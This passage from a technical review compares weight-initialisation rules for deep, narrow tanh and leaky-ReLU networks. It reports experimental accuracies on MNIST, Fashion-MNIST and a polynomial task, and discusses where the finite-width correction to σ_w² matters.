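The mean-field edge-of-chaos rule uses Crinit's target for q* and its first layer, but omits the 1/N correction. At 96 layers, this rule reaches 0.893 accuracy, compared with 0.713 for LeCun. Including the correction adds 0.009, with a standard error of 0.012. Most of Crinit's advantage over the standard rules therefore comes from its choice of point on the critical line and its first layer.

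The effect of the correction is not quite isolated at 96 layers. Crinit has to use the point without biases at that depth, so its steady signal is 0.171 instead of 0.143, and it compresses the inputs by 1.2 nats instead of one. A gain from cancelling the drift could offset a loss from the extra compression.

At 32 layers the two rules share the same q*, so the comparison is cleaner. Caesar extended the comparison to a thousand pairs of networks, each pair with the same random seed and order of training images. Accuracy was 0.95146 with the correction and 0.95140 without it, a difference well within the error. The corrected network was ahead in 494 pairs and behind in 497. But the correction did make training slightly faster. The corrected networks reached 85% accuracy in 158.5 steps on average, compared with 165.7 for the uncorrected ones, and were faster in 731 pairs.

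Orthogonal weights made a larger difference than the correction. At 96 layers and σ_w² = 1, tanh networks with orthogonal weights reached 0.943, well above the score with any Gaussian rule. They reached 0.955 on the mean-field edge of chaos, with or without the correction.

In 96-layer ReLU networks, raising σ_w² from 2 to its corrected value of 2.08 had no measurable effect on accuracy (0.480 against 0.491), as expected, since rescaling the weights cannot change the angles between inputs. Crinit's leaky ReLU, with slope 0.74, reached an accuracy of 0.925, averaged over the 79 of 100 networks that did not diverge. At a third of the learning rate, none diverged and the accuracy was 0.911.

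### Width 32

Halving the width doubles the correction. At 32 layers, Crinit and the mean-field edge of chaos again reached the same accuracy, 0.933, while LeCun's rule reached 0.899. Crinit needed 11% fewer steps than the mean-field edge of chaos (254 instead of 286).

At 96 layers, no tanh rule trained well. The mean-field point reached 0.684, Crinit 0.660 and LeCun's rule 0.307, with the first two about one standard error apart. Those two points fail for different reasons. On the mean-field edge of chaos, a typical squared distance between two inputs shrinks over the depth to e^(−3.6), or about 3%, of its initial value. Crinit's point preserves this distance but has a steady signal of 0.31 and compresses the inputs by 1.9 nats, almost twice the limit. Crinit's leaky ReLU has no steady signal to maintain, and it reached 0.894 in the 78 networks that did not diverge.

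### Tuned weight variances on Fashion-MNIST

A standard rule might do as well as Crinit if someone tuned its weight variance. Caesar tested this on Fashion-MNIST with networks 64 wide, choosing each rule's learning rate and weight variance on 10,000 held-out training images. For tanh networks without biases, the search covered eleven values of σ_w² between 1/3 and 4. These are the test accuracies at 96 layers:

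| Rule | σ_w² | 2 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1 | 0.576 | 0.693 |
| Typical norm preserved | 1.016 | 0.630 | 0.770 |
| Tuned, no biases | 1.19 | 0.766 | 0.840 |
| Tuned, with Crinit's first layer | 1.19 (2 epochs), 1.41 (10 epochs) | 0.800 | 0.859 |
| Crinit with an ordinary first layer | 1.31 | 0.754 | 0.811 |
| Mean-field edge of chaos, Crinit's first layer | 1.24 | 0.793 | 0.861 |
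| Crinit | 1.31 | 0.798 | 0.860 |

Without biases, the best values were 1.19 and 1.41, which are adjacent on the search grid. The two-input value for width 64, 1.31, is between them, and the mean-field value of 1 is far below both. Caesar concludes that the search found the finite-width edge of chaos.

Part of this preference probably arises because raising σ_w² above 1 also gives a tanh network a positive steady signal, and hence some of the nonlinearity it needs at any width. Caesar's search with orthogonal weights supports this, because these weights have a much smaller finite-width shift, yet at 32 layers the search chose 1.41 after two epochs and 1.68 after ten. At 96 layers it chose 1.19 after two epochs and 1.00 after ten. The Gaussian result is therefore consistent with the shifted critical point but does not show that the shift is the cause.

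The rest of Crinit's lead comes from its first layer, as the rows with exchanged first layers show. The tuned rule matches Crinit to within the error when given Crinit's first layer, and Crinit loses about 0.045 at 96 layers when given an ordinary one. Across three families of networks, two depths and two training lengths, Crinit beat the best tuned standard rule in eight of twelve comparisons and tied in four. With an ordinary first layer, Crinit won two, tied nine and lost one. Its benefit therefore comes mostly from the smaller first-layer weights.

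### Width 10 and width 2

Kogler and colleagues tested much narrower networks. Their MNIST network had 100 layers of 10 neurons and a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1. For each rule, they tried six combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with 100 random seeds each. They trained for 200 epochs with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

He's rule gives σ_w² = 1.98 for this activation function. At width 10, the Lyapunov exponent is then −0.144, so 100 layers typically shrink a signal's norm to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ of its starting value. Lyapunov initialisation, which sets the exponent to zero, needs σ_w² = 2.64, a third more. Networks either did not train at all or reached more than 85% accuracy on average, and the corrected rules made success much more likely. Most networks with the standard rules still failed when given adaptive step sizes and long training. Even with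 the corrected rules, few networks exceeded 90%.

The polynomial test used 60 layers of two neurons and the target x⁵ + x² − x for x between −1.5 and 1.5. The table gives the median squared error on the training data, over the best 80 of 100 seeds:

| Rule | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | 3.22 | 3.17 | 3.18 |
| Orthogonal, standard scale | 3.20 | 3.17 | 0.60 |
| Lyapunov, Gaussian weights | 3.01 | 2.38 | 0.63 |
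| Lyapunov, orthogonal weights | 2.57 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Sampled Lyapunov, Gaussian weights | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Sampled Lyapunov, orthogonal weights | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

Under He's rule, the stuck networks had an error near 3.19, which is the error from always outputting the best constant, 0.75. They had thus learned the average of the target but nothing about how it depends on x. Kogler and colleagues attribute this error to a network that outputs zero, but outputting zero would give an error of 3.75.

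A negative exponent can also delay learning without preventing it. Orthogonal weights at the standard scale have an exponent of −0.53 at this width. The median network with these weights was still stuck at 2,000 steps but had learned by 7,000, and it eventually did as well as the corrected Gaussian network.

The average test losses in the same paper are less extreme, at 1.20 for He's rule and 0.12 for sampled orthogonal weights. The average of 1.20 cannot come from the same 80 losses as the median of 3.18, because at least half of those losses would be 3.18 or higher, making the average at least 1.59. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but the averages and medians rank the rules in nearly the same order.

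In a further test, networks of width 2 and depth 30 learned the gradient of the logarithm of a probability density, the function that diffusion models learn. The gains were smaller. The average final test loss was 4.88 with He's rule, 3.82 with standard orthogonal weights, and 3.42 and 2.96 with the two sampled Lyapunov rules.

### Choosing the best of several random draws

The sampled version of Lyapunov initialisation reduces the random spread between networks by keeping the best of several draws, which requires only forward passes.

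In the polynomial network, at width 2 and slope 0.1, each layer adds about 1.36 to the variance of the logarithm of the norm, so after 60 layers the standard deviation is about 9. Half of all networks then have an output norm that is too large or too small by a factor of more than 400. Drawing eight networks (roughly the square root of the depth) and keeping the best typically reduces this factor to 2.6. This explains why the sampled networks had learned much of the polynomial after 500 steps, when the unsampled ones had hardly started.

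On MNIST, the sampled rules were ahead after one and five epochs, but the unsampled ones did better later, which surprised Kogler and colleagues. The benefit is probably smaller because the spread is narrower. At width 10 and depth 100, the standard deviation of the log norm is about 4, so half of the networks are off by a factor of more than about 14. Long training with AdamW can probably correct that, but this would not explain why the sampled networks ended up slightly worse.

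### Earlier evidence from layer widths

Hanin and Rolnick had already linked finite-width noise to training in 2018. They compared five kinds of ReLU network, all with He's rule:

- layers alternating between 30 and 10 neurons;
- a first half of width 30 and a second half of width 10;
- a first half of width 10 and a second half of width 30;
- constant width 15;
- constant width 20.

At equal depth, the networks in the first four groups have the same sum of reciprocal widths, because a layer of width 30 and a layer of width 10 add as much to the sum as two layers of width 15 (1/30 + 1/10 = 2/15). These networks took similar numbers of epochs to reach 20% accuracy on MNIST, although those of width 15 have fewer neurons. The networks of width 20 have a smaller sum and started learning sooner at every depth.

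Hanin and Rolnick attributed the delay to variation in signal size across layers, which makes some parameter updates far too large and others far too small. The typical signal also shrinks in proportion to the same sum, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of variation and shrinkage. They did not test a corrected σ_w². The experiment shows only that finite-width noise slows the start of training.

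A second experiment in the paper shows the effect of a larger error in σ_w². At the time, the Keras and PyTorch versions of He's rule cut off the normal distribution at two standard deviations. This lowers the weight variance by about 23%, which over 100 layers shrinks the mean squared signal by a factor of about 10¹¹. Rules with such errors made it much harder to start training networks that were as wide as they were deep.

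Lee and colleagues instead changed the weight matrices of tanh networks with 20 hidden layers, setting each matrix to the identity plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.085/√N. Such a network resembles a residual network with β = 0.085, and by the formula for linear residual blocks each layer adds about 70 times less noise than a Gaussian layer. They compared this initialization with Xavier's rule, which gives σ_w² = 1 at constant width. The last column of the table gives the drift under Xavier's rule, measured as how far the logarithm of the squared signal would fall over 20 layers of a linear network.

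| Width | MNIST accuracy, Xavier | MNIST accuracy, near-identity | Fall in ln Q over 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 11.5 |
| 8 | 68.0% | 78.0% | 2.6 |
| 32 | 91.7% | 92.5% | 0.63 |
| 128 | 95.5% | 96.1% | 0.16 |
| 512 | 97.4% | 98.0% | 0.04 |

The gain is ten points or more where the drift is well above 1 and less than one point where it is below 1. Finite width cannot explain all of the gain, because on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, near-identity weights gained five points even at width 512, where the drift is negligible.

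The initialization rule can also matter in a narrow network that is too shallow for errors to accumulate across layers. In *Improved weight initialization for deep and narrow feedforward neural network*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained ReLU networks with a single hidden layer of 16 neurons on MNIST. After ten epochs, their non-random orthogonal weights reached 92% accuracy, compared with 77% for He's rule. With 512 neurons, the two were equal. A network with one hidden layer has no edge of chaos, so something else must explain the difference. They designed their weight matrix to keep positive inputs mostly positive, so that ReLU passes them on.

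### A threshold for σ_w²

The theory gives a single critical σ_w², but training succeeds over a range. Caesar varied σ_w² in tanh networks without biases, with width N = 32 and depth 96. Accuracy rose until σ_w² was about 1 + 2/N, or 1.06, and stayed flat up to 1.5. The rise begins near the value that stops a single signal from dying out, and the plateau extends almost to the two-input critical value of 1.54.

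Ghavasieh and colleagues found the same kind of threshold in 300-layer networks. They counted a network as trainable if it reached 97% training accuracy on MNIST within 50 epochs. As the width grew from 200 to 600, the threshold fell towards 1 and the trainable range widened. Deeper networks, up to 500 layers, trained over a narrower range.

They also varied the bias variance σ_b² at width 300. As it increased, the trainable range shrank and moved to larger σ_w², and at σ_b² of about 0.006 no network trained within ten epochs. They conclude that training follows the line where the steady signal responds most strongly to σ_w², not the edge of chaos. The peaks of this response correlated 98% with the onset of training on MNIST and 99% on CIFAR-10.

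Another possible explanation is the compression rate. On the edge of chaos at σ_b² = 0.006, κ is about 0.044, so 300 layers give κL ≈ 13, far above the limit of about 2. The onset of training would also follow the response peak if both occur at the σ_w² where a signal first survives the whole depth. The failure at σ_b² = 0.006 also depends on the training budget, since Bukva and colleagues trained wider networks of up to about 270 layers at σ_b² = 0.05.

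### Why the correction matters at width 10 and not at 64

The drift coefficient times the aspect ratio L/N determines how much a typical network loses without the correction. For tanh networks on the mean-field edge of chaos, the table gives the loss of squared distance between two similar inputs. For leaky ReLU networks with slope 0.1 under He's rule, it gives the loss of squared signal, calculated from the exact exponents.

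| Network | L/N | Accumulated drift | What remains | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, 64 wide, 32 deep | 0.5 | −0.7 | 50% | 4% fewer steps |
| tanh, 32 wide, 32 deep | 1 | −1.4 | 25% | 11% fewer steps |
| tanh, 64 wide, 96 deep | 1.5 | −1.8 | 17% | None measurable |
| tanh, 32 wide, 96 deep | 3 | −3.6 | 3% | None measurable |
| Leaky ReLU, 10 wide, 100 deep | 10 | −29 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | Training becomes much more likely |
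| Leaky ReLU, 2 wide, 60 deep | 30 | −99 | 10⁻⁴³ | The network learns more than a constant |

Networks can still train with losses of the size in the first three rows. Schoenholz and colleagues' depth limit of six correlation depths corresponds to an accumulated drift of −6. The narrow leaky ReLU networks are far beyond that limit, and the tanh networks are within it.

In tanh networks with Gaussian weights, the correction can hardly become important before the network exceeds the compression limit. Without biases, the finite-width edge of chaos in wide networks lies at σ_w² ≈ 1 + √(3/N), where the steady signal is about ½√(3/N) and the compression rate is κ ≈ 2q*² = 1.5/N. Keeping κL below 2 therefore requires a depth L below about 1.3N. At that depth, the drift on the mean-field edge of chaos reaches only about −1.3, which leaves more than a quarter of the squared distance. In a deeper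 network the correction would recover more, but the steady signal it requires compresses the inputs too much, as in the runs at width 32 and depth 96.

Leaky ReLU networks have no such conflict, but the correction does not restore the angles between their inputs. In the MNIST network of width 10, finite-width noise lowers ln sin²θ by roughly 10 to 20 over 100 layers, so before training, different inputs point in almost the same direction at the output. Many of these networks still reached more than 85% accuracy. Long training with AdamW can evidently recover from a loss of similarity information that would keep a network from learning in two epochs, so the one-nat limit may be too strict for long training.

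### What the tests leave open

No experiment has shown that the two-input correction changes the final accuracy of a trained network. Caesar's runs isolate the correction only where it is small, and Kogler and colleagues instead tested a correction to the size of a single signal in a scale-free network. Tanh networks of width 10 to 16 with a few dozen layers would have a larger shift, but neither group trained any. The polynomial results also leave out the worst 20 of every 100 networks, which makes rules that sometimes start with huge outputs look better than they are.

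The data sets are small and easy, and the advantage of careful initialisation shrinks with training time in networks of moderate depth. On Fashion-MNIST at 32 layers, LeCun's rule reached 0.828 and Crinit 0.840 after two epochs, and 0.866 and 0.869 after ten. At 96 layers the gap stayed large, at 0.693 against 0.860. Ghavasieh and colleagues measured accuracy only on the training images, so their maps show how well a network fits its data, not how well it generalises.

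The tests left out normalisation layers and residual connections so that the initialisation alone would determine whether a network trains. Most deep networks in practice use both, which remove much of the accumulated loss, so the tests make σ_w² look more important than it usually is.
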